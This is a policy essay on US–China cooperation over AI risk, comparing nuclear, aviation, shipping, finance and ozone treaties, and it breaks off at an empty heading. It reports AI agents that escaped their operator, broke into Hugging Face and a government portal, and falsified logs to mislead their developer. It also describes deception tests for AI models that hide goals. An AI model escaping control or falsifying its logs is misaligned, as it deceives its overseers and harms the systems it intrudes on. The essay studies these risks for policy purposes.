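In 1958 the Soviet deputy health minister, Viktor Zhdanov, asked the World Health Organization to eradicate smallpox worldwide. The Soviet Union had eliminated the disease at home, but travellers still brought in hundreds of cases a year, many across its borders with countries such as Iran and Afghanistan. Every country without smallpox had to keep vaccinating as long as any other country had it. Zhdanov argued that a global campaign would cost less than vaccinating forever, according to Manela's *A Pox on Your Narrative*.

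Little happened until the United States gave its support in 1965, partly to repair its reputation during the Vietnam War. The following year the WHO's members approved a ten-year plan to eradicate smallpox by two votes, and an American, D. A. Henderson, took charge. The United States provided much of the money. The Soviet Union donated more than 80 percent of the vaccine, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Preventing Disease*.

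The partners shared practical knowledge as well as supplies. Henderson recalls in *Lessons from the eradication of smallpox* (Henderson and Klepac, 2013) that perhaps 80 percent of the vaccine intended for the programme in 1967 was seriously substandard. Experts from major laboratories wrote a production manual, helped other countries' laboratories follow it, and brought all the vaccine up to standard by 1973. Local health workers reported cases every week, and teams vaccinated the people around each outbreak. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in October 1977.

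Neither superpower opened its military research. The Russian virologist Lev Sandakhchiev recalled that each suspected the other might use smallpox research for weapons (in *We'd Better Think Twice Before Eradicating All Smallpox Virus Stocks*), and Soviet defectors later described a secret programme to do so. The eradication campaign ended a disease that was killing about two million people a year, but it did nothing about smallpox weapons. This shows fairly clearly what cooperation that leaves out military work can achieve and what it can miss.

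### The Joint Verification Experiment

In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. The US Senate did not ratify the treaty for 16 years. The debate was ostensibly about whether the United States could measure Soviet tests accurately enough, but *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) attributes the delay more to disputes within the US government about whether limiting tests was worthwhile. To settle whether the measurements were accurate enough, the two governments decided to compare their methods on real explosions, one in Nevada in August 1988 and one at Semipalatinsk, in Soviet Kazakhstan, in September.

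The American method placed an electrical cable in a hole near the bomb and estimated the size of the explosion from how fast the shock wave crushed and shortened the cable. The Soviet side preferred seismic instruments, which can measure the tremor from thousands of kilometres away. Lamb (1988), in *Monitoring Yields of Underground Nuclear Tests Using Hydrodynamic Methods*, describes a 105-page agreement that let both sides use both methods at both sites. Each government also gave the other seismic records, geological information and estimated yields for five of its past tests.

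The bomb designs stayed secret. A nuclear explosion produces an electromagnetic pulse that the cable can pick up, and a detailed recording of the pulse would reveal how the bomb worked, so American engineers built their recorder so that it could not capture that detail. The Soviet Union had first proposed that each side bring its own bomb to the other's test site, so that the visitors would know the expected yield. Instead, each country exploded its own bomb at home, and both agreed to treat one of the cable measurements as the official yield.

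The measurements were awkward for Washington because the American cables put the Nevada test at 155 to 163 kilotons, above the treaty limit, while the Soviet seismic reading matched the planned 140, according to press reports that van der Vink and Paine cite. A US statement that September (Reagan Library, 1988) nevertheless said the experiments had shown that the cable method was effective. The scientists probably achieved more by working together than through the measurements. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment* credits them with building the confidence that made ratification possible in 1990. They did so even though both delegations included intelligence agents, according to the UNLV Nevada Test Site Oral History Project's *Interview with Troy Wade* (2004).

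Rivals do not always need a military exclusion to cooperate, since the experiment and the nuclear locks both concerned weapons. Both revealed little beyond what was needed, as did the sensor at the Soviet missile factory. An exclusion helps when negotiators cannot separate useful information from secrets that precisely.

### Deception tests and bioweapon tests

A deception test checks whether an AI model misleads the people assessing it. Testers might give the model a task that gives it an incentive to break a rule, ask what it did, and compare the answer with a record of its actions. They can also train a model to hide a particular goal and see whether auditors who don't know the goal can discover it.

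The American and Chinese governments both have reason to want such tests, since neither can rely on a model that deceives its developer. The methods would add little to a model's abilities, and researchers could try them on open-weight models without seeing a rival's best system. The main danger is that a developer who knows the exact test can train a model to pass it without making the model honest. American and Chinese researchers could therefore share the general method and their results on open-weight models, while each side kept its own test scenarios private.

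Tests of bioweapon knowledge address a harm that is at least as serious and just as widely shared, but they are much riskier to exchange. A good test contains difficult questions about making or spreading a pathogen, with correct answers. A developer could use these to train a model in the skills the test is meant to detect. The questions might also show what a government's scientists know about biological weapons and which steps they think an attacker would find hardest. If the file leaked, a terrorist could learn from it directly.

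The two sides could still agree on when a company must run such a test, how it should protect the questions, and what it should do if a model scores too high. Each government would write its own questions and test its own companies' models. It could tell the other whether a model had exceeded the agreed limit, but the other would have to trust that the test was hard enough. Bucknall and colleagues point to early experiments with secure computing environments that keep test questions private during an evaluation. These might eventually let one side test the other's model without either revealing its secrets.

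### What experts already do together

American and Chinese researchers have cooperated more than their governments have. China became the most common foreign partner for American authors of AI safety papers in 2017, according to Bucknall and colleagues, although most of those papers have no foreign co-author. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Western and Chinese scientists, has produced several joint statements. Participants at its 2024 meeting in Venice identified verification research as promising for joint work.

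Chinese and Western groups have held about a dozen informal discussions since 2023, The Korea Times reports. Some include officials in a private capacity, and others only outside experts. Concordia AI found that the number of papers on frontier AI safety published in China each month rose by about 60 percent between June 2025 and April 2026. That figure doesn't measure quality or joint work, but it suggests that Chinese researchers have more to contribute than before and that American researchers would learn from them too.

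Expert talks can also continue when official ones stop. In July 2026, American and Chinese specialists discussed nuclear security at a centre near Beijing that their governments had opened together ten years earlier. Strategic competition had by then derailed the official work, according to NTI, the American nonprofit that helped host the meeting. But experts can't commit their governments or companies to anything. They also face Chinese suspicion that safety is a pretext. A social media account linked to China's state broadcaster warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain the country's technological rise, according to the Korea Times. A deception test that both sides helped design would be harder to dismiss as a pretext than one from Washington.

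### Are narrow subjects chosen because they matter little?

Sceptics have a good case from the history of nuclear testing. Nixon's arms control agency recommended a limit of 75 kilotons, but the Pentagon insisted on at least 150, probably because that would interfere least with American weapons. van der Vink and Paine argue that opponents of a complete test ban later used the dispute over measurement to delay one. The cable method suited them because it works only where engineers have prepared for an announced explosion, so it could not detect a secret test under a complete ban. A former Pentagon official said some colleagues saw this limitation as an advantage.

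Similarly, two governments could spend years on a glossary of AI incidents while their companies kept competing. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, told Lim and Kok that the proposed alert system would do little to reduce competition, because companies on both sides would keep seeking an advantage.

A problem can matter a great deal without affecting who wins a rivalry. Smallpox killed an estimated 300 million people in the twentieth century, more than twice as many as all the century's wars, as Manela points out, and eradicating it did not give either superpower a military lead. Preventing an engineered pandemic or a large escape of AI agents would be valuable in the same way. Narrow cooperation is a poor substitute for limits on the race, but it can prevent harms that would occur even if the race slowed.

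To avoid choosing subjects with no practical effect, negotiators can ask what a developer would have to do differently. A joint statement that deception is dangerous requires nothing of developers, whereas a deception test that both governments require before release could delay a product. Negotiators should also prefer methods that would still be useful under a stricter agreement. Unlike the nuclear cable, a reliable way to confirm which model a company had tested would meet this standard, because a future agreement on training limits would also need a way to tell models apart.

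## Telling a rival about an AI accident

Warning another country about an accident is even less demanding than running a common safety test. A promise to do so limits no model, admits no inspectors and costs almost nothing until something goes wrong. Rivals who cannot agree on this are unlikely to agree on anything stricter. But a bare promise to "communicate" about incidents can mean almost anything, so negotiators have to settle several details:

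- What counts as an incident. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted by The Straits Times, asked whether the American and Chinese governments would include a stolen model, an intrusion that used AI or a market crash.
- The threshold, meaning how serious an incident must be before a government has to report it.
- The deadline, and when the clock starts. It could start when the incident happens, when the company notices or when the government finds out.
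- Who sends the warning and who receives it.
- What the warning must contain.
- What follows, including what happens to a government that stays silent.

### Chernobyl and the 1986 convention

A reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded early on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government did not warn its neighbours. On the morning of 28 April a worker at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden set off a radiation alarm, and Swedish officials soon worked out that the fallout had come from the Soviet Union. The Soviet government admitted the accident in a few sentences that evening, almost three days after the explosion.

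Governments then moved fast. Mikhail Gorbachev proposed an international early-warning system in a televised speech on 14 May. Experts met at the IAEA in Vienna on 21 July and finished a draft in under four weeks. States adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident on 26 September, five months after the explosion, and the United States, the Soviet Union and China all signed it that day. It entered into force a month later, because it needed the consent of only three states. The drafters had a head start because the IAEA had published voluntary guidelines on the same subject in January 1985, though governments had shown little interest in making them binding until Chernobyl.

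The convention's duty to notify applies to an accident that releases radioactive material, or probably will, if the material may cross a border and could matter for radiological safety in another state. The government responsible must notify the affected states and the IAEA "forthwith". It gives the time, place and nature of the accident, then follows up with the likely cause, the expected spread and the weather. Each party names a contact point that must be available around the clock. An affected state can ask for more information, and the responsible government must answer promptly, but the convention sets no penalty for staying silent.

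The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident is most useful for AI in its treatment of military accidents. Article 1's list of covered facilities and activities begins with "any nuclear reactor wherever located", which includes reactors on submarines and at weapons plants, and no clause exempts armed forces. The list omits nuclear weapons, but Article 3 lets states report other accidents voluntarily, and the five recognised nuclear powers, including the United States and China, have declared that they intend to report accidents with nuclear weapons too. Governments could accept a binding duty to report military reactor accidents partly because a warning about fallout reveals fairly little about how a reactor works.

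The convention's limits became clear in autumn 2017, when laboratories across Europe detected a cloud of radioactive ruthenium. Their measurements pointed to a source in the southern Urals, where Russia reprocesses nuclear fuel at its Mayak plant. Russia denied that the plant was responsible, and no other government accepted responsibility. The levels over Europe were too low to endanger anyone's health, so even if Mayak was the source, Russia could argue that the release never met the convention's threshold for notification.

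Definitions can matter just as much. In August 2019 an explosion during a Russian weapons test near the White Sea killed at least five nuclear specialists. Russia's nuclear company said the test involved an "isotope power source", while an American official later said a nuclear reaction had occurred during the recovery of a nuclear-powered missile. The convention covers every reactor, but it covers isotopes only for listed uses, which do not include missiles. Russia would therefore have had no binding duty to report the accident under its own description, but probably would have had one under the American description if the release was serious enough.

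### A purely naval agreement

The United States and the Soviet Union showed that rivals could manage accidents between their armed forces. In the 1960s their warships and aircraft regularly harassed one another at sea, and some ships collided. The United States proposed talks in 1968, and the Soviet Union accepted in 1970. The two navies signed the Incidents at Sea agreement in May 1972 after only two rounds of negotiation.

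The agreement covers warships, naval auxiliaries and military aircraft, so it is the reverse of a civilian agreement. Most of it concerns conduct. Ships that follow the other navy must keep a safe distance, and crews may not simulate attacks by aiming guns or missiles at the other side's ships. The navies also promised, as a rule, three to five days' notice of activities that would endanger shipping or aircraft. After a collision or other incident, they exchange information through naval attachés in each other's capitals, and officers from both sides meet every year to review what has happened.

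Neither navy had to reveal its plans or reduce its fleet. The rules also covered behaviour the other side could see, so a captain who broke them could expect a complaint with photographs. Submerged submarines, which were much harder to see and far more secret, stayed largely outside the agreement.

AI accidents lack some of these advantages. Two captains usually know whose ship hit theirs, but a company whose network has been invaded may not know who built the agents responsible. An AI agreement can still copy the routine of yearly meetings. Naval officers who met every year knew whom to contact and had practice discussing embarrassing events, even when relations between their governments were bad.

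### The American and Chinese talks of 2026

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in May 2024. That November the two presidents agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the official AI talks then stopped. The Beijing summit of May 2026 promised to end a two-year freeze, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* in the newsletter aisafetychina.

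Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026) recounts that after the summit, Bessent spoke of a "protocol" of best practices to keep powerful models away from nonstate actors. Accidents were not yet the main subject. The Chinese foreign ministry confirmed on 19 May only that the two governments would hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

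The focus had widened by September, probably in part because OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July. Lim and Kok reported that Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September and proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. Bessent told CNBC that the two sides wanted a common understanding of the main risks, including runaway agents, according to the Hong Kong Economic Journal's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*.

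China's commerce ministry said the first session of the new AI dialogue took place in New York as part of the two countries' trade talks (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Including it in the trade talks gives the dialogue senior leadership and a regular place on the calendar, but also ties AI safety to tariffs and chip restrictions. In addition, neither Bessent nor He runs an agency that would respond to a cyber incident.

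Trump and Xi endorsed the dialogue and the incident channel in Washington later that week. In statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, the White House said the next exchange would take place "by" November and the Chinese government said "in" November. Neither statement defined an incident, set a deadline or named an office to receive a warning.

*中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, an article from 玉渊谭天 (Yuyuan Tantian), a social media account with links to China's state broadcaster, gives a more informative account of what remained to be settled. It cites people involved in the negotiations on the Chinese side, who said the November session would take up specific problems. It argues that the governments should first agree on what makes a risk "major" and a loss of control "serious", then decide which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share and what to do if one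 side fails to report. This covers nearly the whole list at the start of this section. The article is commentary, not an official proposal, but it suggests that people close to the talks understood how little the September text had settled.

Bessent gave the clearest American description in a speech on 10 November. According to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report from the Russian state news outlet Sputnik, he said the two countries would have a direct channel for prompt warning of serious AI incidents and would exchange testing practices. "Prompt" and "serious" at least suggest a deadline and a threshold, though a government could interpret both words as it liked.

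The Shenzhen meeting on 19 November produced no further public details about the incident channel. The Chinese account recorded a promise of greater cooperation on AI, and The Straits Times reported no major breakthrough. The next day, Bessent announced an understanding on human involvement in military decisions, which has no stated connection to the channel.

Taiwan's United Daily News reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that the second session of the dialogue was due on 27 November. Three days before that date, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article by Gilad Abiri in the Chinese business magazine Caixin, still listed it as due that month. By early December there was no public report that the session had taken place or of anything it had decided. It may have happened quietly or been postponed. Either way, officials had no published terms to follow if an AI agent escaped.

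| | Nuclear convention (1986) | Incidents at Sea (1972) | US–China AI channel (early December 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts | Accidents in listed facilities and activities | Collisions and other incidents between the two navies | No published definition |
| Threshold | Possible release across a border that could affect another state's safety | No minimum level of damage | Bessent spoke of "serious" incidents |
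| Deadline | "Forthwith" | None for incidents; usually 3–5 days' notice of dangerous activities | Bessent spoke of "prompt" warning |
| Sender and receiver | Government to affected states and the IAEA | Navy to navy through attachés | No published contact points |
| Content | Time, place, nature, likely cause and spread | "Appropriate information" | No published list |
| What follows | Updates and consultations, no penalty | Yearly review | Further talks |
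| Military sources | Reactors covered, weapons voluntary | Covers only military ships and aircraft | No published rule |

### The separate military talks

UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*, citing the South China Morning Post, reports that a US-Chinese military working group on crisis communication, the subject of the memorandum promised in September, met for the first time in Washington on 2 and 3 November. A Pentagon official responsible for China policy and a Chinese senior colonel led the delegations. The two sides discussed ways to exchange information quickly, but the Pentagon gave no details of any agreement.

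The two governments have therefore divided the subject between economic officials, who handle AI incidents, and defence officials, who handle military crises, without writing a military exclusion. Neither group is clearly responsible for an incident that involves both an army and an AI system. Each could reasonably assume that the other would report it, which could be disastrous in the first hours of a crisis.

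### Would anyone have had to report the Hugging Face break-in?

The July case is a good test because it was a real accident with a victim. OpenAI and Hugging Face are both American companies, so one could warn the other without a treaty.

If the victim had been a similar platform in China, the September text would not clearly have obliged Washington to say anything, because it creates a channel but no published duty to use it. A duty to report threats to "national security", the phrase Bessent used in New York, might not have applied either. American officials could have called the break-in a commercial matter, while Chinese officials watched hundreds of American agents move through a system that Chinese developers rely on.

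A rule based on effects would give a clearer answer. It might require a government to warn the other within 24 hours of learning that an AI system had escaped its operator's control and had entered, or was likely to enter, computers in the other country, if it could do serious harm there. The rule would cover likely entry and possible harm because a warning is meant to prevent damage. Entry into a platform that distributes models would probably require a warning, since the system might be able to tamper with files that many others download.

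A rule like this would also fit the OpenAI agents' intrusion into an Australian government portal, which did cross a border. But a channel between the United States and China would not notify Australia. The nuclear convention avoids this problem by requiring notice to every state that may be affected. An AI agreement that began with two countries could require the same notice to other states without including them in the talks.

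A 24-hour reporting deadline works only if somebody knows what happened. Agents that falsify logs, as OpenAI's did, may mislead their developer for days, and the victim may notice the accident first. The developer would then have to tell its government, which US federal law does not specifically require. Lim and Kok point out that the proposed alert system gives no role to the private sector, although companies would have most of the information. Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, told Yuyuan Tantian that his state could try out cooperation with China before the federal government did. However, a state cannot speak for the Pentagon or the intelligence agencies.

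The case would be hardest if an American army unit had been testing the same agents on its own network and they had broken into the Chinese platform. An agreement covering only civilian AI would not require Washington to report the break-in. The military memorandum might not help either, because it concerns crises between armed forces and the victim is a company. Yet a warning would be most valuable in this case, because China would be quickest to suspect an attack.

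Notification rules should not exclude military systems, since a country can give a useful warning without revealing that the system was military. The 1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident covers reactor accidents that may affect other countries, whoever owns the reactor. An AI agreement could likewise cover any system that escapes into another country's networks.

Armies would still not report everything. A cyber unit whose agent spread beyond its target during a secret operation would be very reluctant to admit it, whatever the agreement required. Negotiators could follow the nuclear precedent by making reporting voluntary for AI built as a weapon and compulsory for everything else. This would leave a serious gap, but a much smaller one than excluding every system an army runs would.

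### Why a government might keep quiet

The simplest objection is that a government may decide not to report. Its choice depends on the embarrassment of reporting, the penalty for a cover-up and the chance of getting caught. Suppose reporting would do a government 2 units of harm and an exposed cover-up would do it 10. If nothing else matters, it will stay silent whenever the chance of exposure is below 20 percent.

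A large radiation leak is nearly impossible to hide. The Soviet Union could no longer keep Chernobyl secret once the fallout set off an alarm at Forsmark in Sweden, and governments since then have known that their neighbours have detectors. An accident involving AI agents is easier to hide because the agents can work through rented computers in several countries and erase their traces. A reporting duty copied from the nuclear convention would therefore be weaker for AI.

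Negotiators could make a cover-up riskier by having companies keep logs where their AI agents cannot alter them. They could also make honesty less risky by agreeing that a prompt report is not an admission of legal responsibility. The agreement could let the victim's government ask whether an intrusion came from the other country and require an answer within a day. Silence is easier to excuse than a false answer, which would clearly breach the agreement if discovered later.

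Bessent told CNBC that OpenAI's management, not a group of agents, was to blame for the Hugging Face break-in, and that the laboratories could slow down whenever they wanted. A government that blames the company for an accident can report it to a rival without much loss of face, but the company then has more reason to hide the accident from its government.

### Weakness, deception and unanswered calls

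A report can also expose weaknesses. Exact details of how agents escaped might show a rival how to attack the same laboratory, and details of what they reached might reveal an unrepaired flaw in the victim's systems. The nuclear convention lets a government give some information in confidence, but that offers little protection when the recipient is the rival.

The first warning can leave most of that out, because the recipient mainly needs to recognise the agents and shut them off. An explanation of the cause can wait until the developer has repaired the flaw, and the parties may never need to exchange the full technical details. Even instructions for blocking an agent reveal something about it, so some loss of secrecy is unavoidable. But if the agents were loose in someone else's computers, investigators could study them there directly, so the government would usually have to accept that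 loss anyway.

A more worrying possibility is that a government attacks a rival on purpose and then reports a runaway agent. An apology is easy to make, so the recipient would be right to doubt it. Practical help is more convincing. If the sender identifies the servers its agents are using, cuts off their computing power and explains how to remove them, it gives up the chance to do further damage with them. This is a fairly good test for sabotage, because a saboteur wants the damage to continue. It is much less useful for detecting spying, because a thief who has already copied the data can help and still keep it. An agreement should therefore leave the recipient free to investigate and defend itself after a warning.

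Finally, the person at the other end may not answer. Lim and Kok recall that American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts after US planes mistakenly bombed China's embassy in Belgrade in 1999. In August 2022, China suspended a military hotline because the US House speaker had visited Taiwan. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from the US defence secretary about a Chinese balloon that American forces had shot down. The two sides agreed to restore the hotline in November 2023 but have made little use of it since, according to UA.News.

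Separating AI from military matters only partly protects against this. When China cut military contacts in 2022, it also suspended talks on climate change and cooperation against drugs, although neither had anything to do with Taiwan. The AI dialogue is similarly exposed because it is part of the trade talks.

It would help to send warnings in writing. Senior officials may refuse a call because answering it commits them to a position before their leaders have chosen one, but a technician who receives a written alert can start blocking an agent without taking a position. The Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow carried written messages, and operators tested it every hour. Both countries' cyber emergency teams already work around the clock and would be better recipients than a treasury secretary. They could start with a monthly test message and an exercise based on the Hugging Face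 case, in which one team reports an escaped agent and the other has to find it.

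## Common standards enforced through access to markets

A quick warning can limit the damage after AI agents escape, but it doesn't make escapes rarer. Making them rarer would require companies everywhere to train and test their models to a similar standard. A government that enforces such a standard alone slows down its own companies but not foreign ones. Trager and colleagues propose to solve this through trade. Only countries that enforced the standard could sell AI products to other participating countries and buy chips from them.

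### How certification would work

The proposal assumes that the leading AI countries have already set up regulators of their own. It then has these steps:

1. A group of governments founds an International AI Organization (IAIO), which sets minimum safety standards with help from national regulators, companies and outside experts.
2. The IAIO checks whether each country has put the standards into law and whether its regulator can enforce them. If so, it certifies the country. It does not certify companies or models.
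3. Certified countries bar imports of any product whose supply chain includes AI from an uncertified country.
4. They may also refuse to sell chips and other AI inputs to uncertified countries.

Trager and colleagues leave the content of the standards open but sketch a version with three licences. A developer would need one for any model that takes more than about 10²⁴ operations to train. A company would need another if its training used more than a set amount of computing power. Data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips would need the third, and could lose it for renting computing power to unlicensed developers. A country without the staff to check compliance could ask the IAIO to monitor companies on its behalf, though its own authorities would still impose any penalties.

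### Why national regulators deal with the laboratories

American officials would examine American laboratories and Chinese officials would examine Chinese ones, so that foreign inspectors would not see the laboratories' methods. The IAIO would mainly examine the officials. The drawback is that inspections by a country's own officials are less credible. Hans Blix, as head of the IAEA, compared its work to lift inspections and said that a sign saying the owner had inspected the lift might not be as convincing as one from an outside inspector.

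Explaining a standard could also reveal secrets. Suppose an American laboratory found a way to train models with a tenth of the usual computing power. The 10²⁴ threshold would then be too high, but explaining why would tell rivals about the discovery. A government could recommend a lower threshold without giving its reasons, much as governments pass intelligence to the IAEA without revealing their sources. Trager and colleagues admit that this would be less persuasive. China would probably suspect that an unexplained American limit had more to do with competition than with safety.

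### Making enforcement a condition of certification

Trade bans often fail because each country would rather leave enforcement to the others. A country that stops buying from a rule-breaker has to pay more or go without, while all the members share the benefit. Trager and colleagues therefore propose a stronger version, in which a country can keep its certificate only if its own laws contain the trade bans. A member that kept trading with an uncertified country would risk losing access to every other member's market. Members would therefore enforce the bans by default, and governments would have to organise to avoid doing so.

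This version could also collapse more easily. If the United States left, every remaining member would have to stop buying American AI products or lose its certificate. Some would probably leave too, and the rest would then lose less by leaving. Trager and colleagues accept that the departure of a few key markets could reduce the agreement to its weaker form or end it.

They cite a large review of research on treaties as evidence that agreements enforced through trade and finance are the most likely to work. But the successful treaties in that review were about trade and finance, which are easier subjects. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, explains why. Trade is between pairs of countries, so a country hurt by an illegal tariff can impose one of its own and hurt only the offender. A careless AI developer puts everybody at risk, and no single victim has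 the same reason to retaliate. Aviation, shipping and banking are a better test of the proposal, because governments use access to those markets to enforce safety or legal standards.

### Aviation audits

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, sets safety standards and audits the authorities that oversee each country's airlines and airports. ICAO's *USOAP CMA Report* explains that auditors look for eight "critical elements" of good oversight and that each country gets a score for how fully it has put them into practice. By the end of 2010, ICAO had audited 93 percent of its members, whose airlines accounted for 99 percent of world air traffic, according to the Flight Safety Foundation. ICAO found that scores were correlated with accident rates. This is encouraging, but the correlation may partly reflect wealth, since richer countries tend to have both better regulators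 and newer aircraft.

ICAO cannot ground an aircraft, so other governments impose the penalties. In May 2021 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) found that Mexico did not meet ICAO standards and lowered its rating. The penalty was fairly mild. The FAA's *Federal Aviation Administration Announces Results of Mexico’s Safety Assessment* (2021) says that Mexican airlines could keep their existing flights to the United States but not add routes, and that American airlines could no longer sell seats on Mexican flights under their own names. By the first half of 2023, the main Mexican airlines' share of the market for flights between the two countries had fallen from 32 percent to about 27 percent, according to Argus Media's *Mexico regains top aviation safety rating* (2023).

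The FAA also sent experts to help the Mexican regulator and restored Mexico's top rating after 28 months, as it announced in *Federal Aviation Administration Returns Mexico to Highest Aviation Safety Status* (2023). Thailand took much longer to recover. It lost its top rating in 2015, and its aviation authority, CAAT, did not pass the final assessment until March 2025. The EU can go further than the FAA did with Mexico and ban every airline from a country whose oversight it distrusts, as it did with Indonesia in 2007. China recognises foreign crew licences only if they meet ICAO standards. The United States and China, the two leading AI countries, therefore already make access to their aviation markets depend on an international standard.

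Trager and colleagues point out that civil aviation accidents fell from 41 in 1944, the year of ICAO's founding treaty, to 23 in 2019, while passenger numbers rose many thousandfold. Aircraft also improved greatly over that period, so ICAO deserves only part of the credit. Its auditors worked from engineering standards that decades of accident investigations had tested, and no comparable standards exist for frontier AI.

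### Port inspections

Some shipowners register their vessels in countries with lax oversight, so the International Maritime Organization (IMO), ICAO's counterpart for shipping, relies on ports to catch violations that those countries miss. Under MARPOL, the pollution treaty, port officials can check a foreign ship's certificate, inspect the ship if they have clear grounds for doubt, and keep it from sailing while it threatens the marine environment. They must treat ships from non-member countries no more favourably than those from member countries, so an owner gains little by registering a ship outside the treaty.

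Rules before MARPOL limited how much oil a tanker could discharge at sea, where hardly anyone was watching. MARPOL added equipment standards, such as separate tanks for ballast water, which inspectors can see in port. *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2019) attributes the success of the tanker standard partly to coastal states' own interest in keeping polluting ships out. It also helped that a tanker becomes less useful with every port that refuses it.

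An AI standard would likewise need something that a foreign regulator can check. A rule that companies must supervise their agents carefully would be hard to check, as the old discharge limits were. A signed record that a particular model passed an agreed test would be easier to check, like the separate tanks, although a company could forge a record much more easily than a tank.

### Money-laundering lists

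The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 countries founded, comes closest to certifying governments in the way the IAIO would. It reviews each country's measures against money laundering and terrorist financing, and publishes a "grey list" and a more serious "black list" of countries whose measures are weak. Grey-listing imposes no formal restrictions, but *Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (Verastegui Lira, 2026) explains that foreign banks may respond by cutting payment services, credit for trade and the links that local banks need for international transfers.

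The measured effects are large. Kida and Paetzold (2021), in a working paper for the International Monetary Fund, found a significant drop in capital flowing into grey-listed countries. White & Case's *The Economic Impact of FATF Grey-Listing* puts the average drop at 7.6 percent of GDP. The law firm also describes one study in which payments from abroad fell by up to 10 percent and another in which cross-border liabilities fell by about 16 percent. Researchers can't easily isolate the effect of the listing because, as Verastegui Lira points out, banks may react while FATF is still evaluating a country.

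Governments change their laws under this pressure. Trager and colleagues report that 76 percent of countries complied with FATF's recommendations in 2022, up from 36 percent in 2012. They also concede that it is hard to tell whether money laundering has fallen. An IAIO could have the same problem if governments passed strong laws but their laboratories changed little in practice.

FATF's methods also hurt people who have done nothing wrong. A bank may find it cheaper to leave a risky country than to check each customer there, which can cut off charities and migrants who send money home. FATF began a project on these unintended consequences in 2021. An AI import ban would similarly take foreign customers away from every company in an uncertified country, including the careful ones.

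### Why the Montreal Protocol enforced itself

The 1987 Montreal Protocol was harder to achieve because countries had to give up a valuable product, chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs). Manufacturers used CFCs in refrigerators and spray cans, but the chemicals destroy the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet light. Barrett argues that a treaty on such a problem must simultaneously attract members, get them to comply and make them change their behaviour substantially. The protocol did all three because it was largely self-enforcing, meaning each country did better by joining and complying as long as enough others did.

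The Montreal Protocol's trade limits gave countries the main reason to join. UNEP's *Article 4* banned imports of the main CFCs from non-members starting in 1990 and exports to them starting in 1993. The threat was credible because members had a selfish reason to carry it out. Barrett explains that production would otherwise have moved to countries outside the treaty and cancelled out the members' own cuts. The threat was enough, and members did not have to impose the bans. According to Duncan Brack, the negotiators later disagreed about whether the bans were mainly meant to attract members or to stop industry from moving. Treaties on endangered species and hazardous waste also have rules on trade with non-members, which *Non-Party Trade Provisions in Multilateral Environmental Agreements* (2023) describes as a way to reward joining and discourage free riding.

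From 1990, richer members also paid poorer countries' compliance costs through a Multilateral Fund, which had collected $2.27 billion by July 2007. India had planned to make more CFCs and at first refused to join. It changed its mind in 1992 as its potential export market shrank and the fund offered to pay for the transition, according to Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*.

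Finally, companies could make substitutes for CFCs. The firms that already produced CFCs were best placed to do this, so the treaty opened a new market for them as it closed the old one. Barrett's *Negotiating the next climate change treaty* (Policy Exchange, 2009) describes how an expert panel with close ties to industry advised governments on what each sector could replace. Once a substitute existed, governments could phase out the older chemical, and this prospect encouraged companies to look for more substitutes.

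Even Barrett calls these starting conditions unusually favourable. *On the preconditions for large-scale collective action* adds that scientists agreed on the cause, that the public could easily understand the risk of skin cancer, and that for most countries the benefits of acting exceeded the costs. Frontier AI meets only some of these conditions:

| Condition | Ozone | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
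| Countries that act alone lose business to others | Yes | Yes |
| Officials can recognise the restricted goods | Mostly | Chips yes, AI models and products rarely |
| Members can manage without outsiders' products | Yes, once the main producers joined | Doubtful without the United States or China |
| Companies have a safer substitute | Yes | Not for the most capable models |
| Poorer countries get help with the costs | Multilateral Fund | No fund; the IAIO could offer monitoring |
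| Experts agree on the danger | Broadly | They disagree about its size |

The lack of a substitute is probably the greatest weakness. Refrigerators still work with a different coolant, but a government that holds back a powerful model may have nothing equally useful to offer in its place. A standard that only requires testing avoids most of this problem because companies can still sell the models that pass.

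### How many countries have to join first?

Trade pressure grows with membership, so an agreement may need to reach a certain size before it attracts anyone else. Barrett and Dannenberg model this with N identical countries that all trade with one another. Let L be what each of two countries loses when they put tariffs on each other, and F what a country saves by ignoring the standard, after subtracting the harm this does to itself. Suppose k other countries have joined, members put tariffs on outsiders, and outsiders retaliate. It follows from their assumptions that another country gains by joining only if:

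L × k − L × (N − 1 − k) > F

A country that joins avoids trade losses with members but takes on trade losses with outsiders. With 11 countries, L = 1 and F = 4, a country should join only if at least eight of the other ten already have. Below that number, every country prefers to stay out, even if all of them would be better off if they all joined.

A treaty can overcome this obstacle by delaying its trade bans until enough countries have ratified it. In Barrett and Dannenberg's laboratory experiments, groups that needed a majority to link trade to a shared goal attempted it less often than groups in which a single player could impose the link, but they coordinated more successfully overall. An IAIO should therefore probably begin with common standards and audits, and start the import bans only when its members account for a set share of the global AI market.

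### A mid-sized country works out the cost

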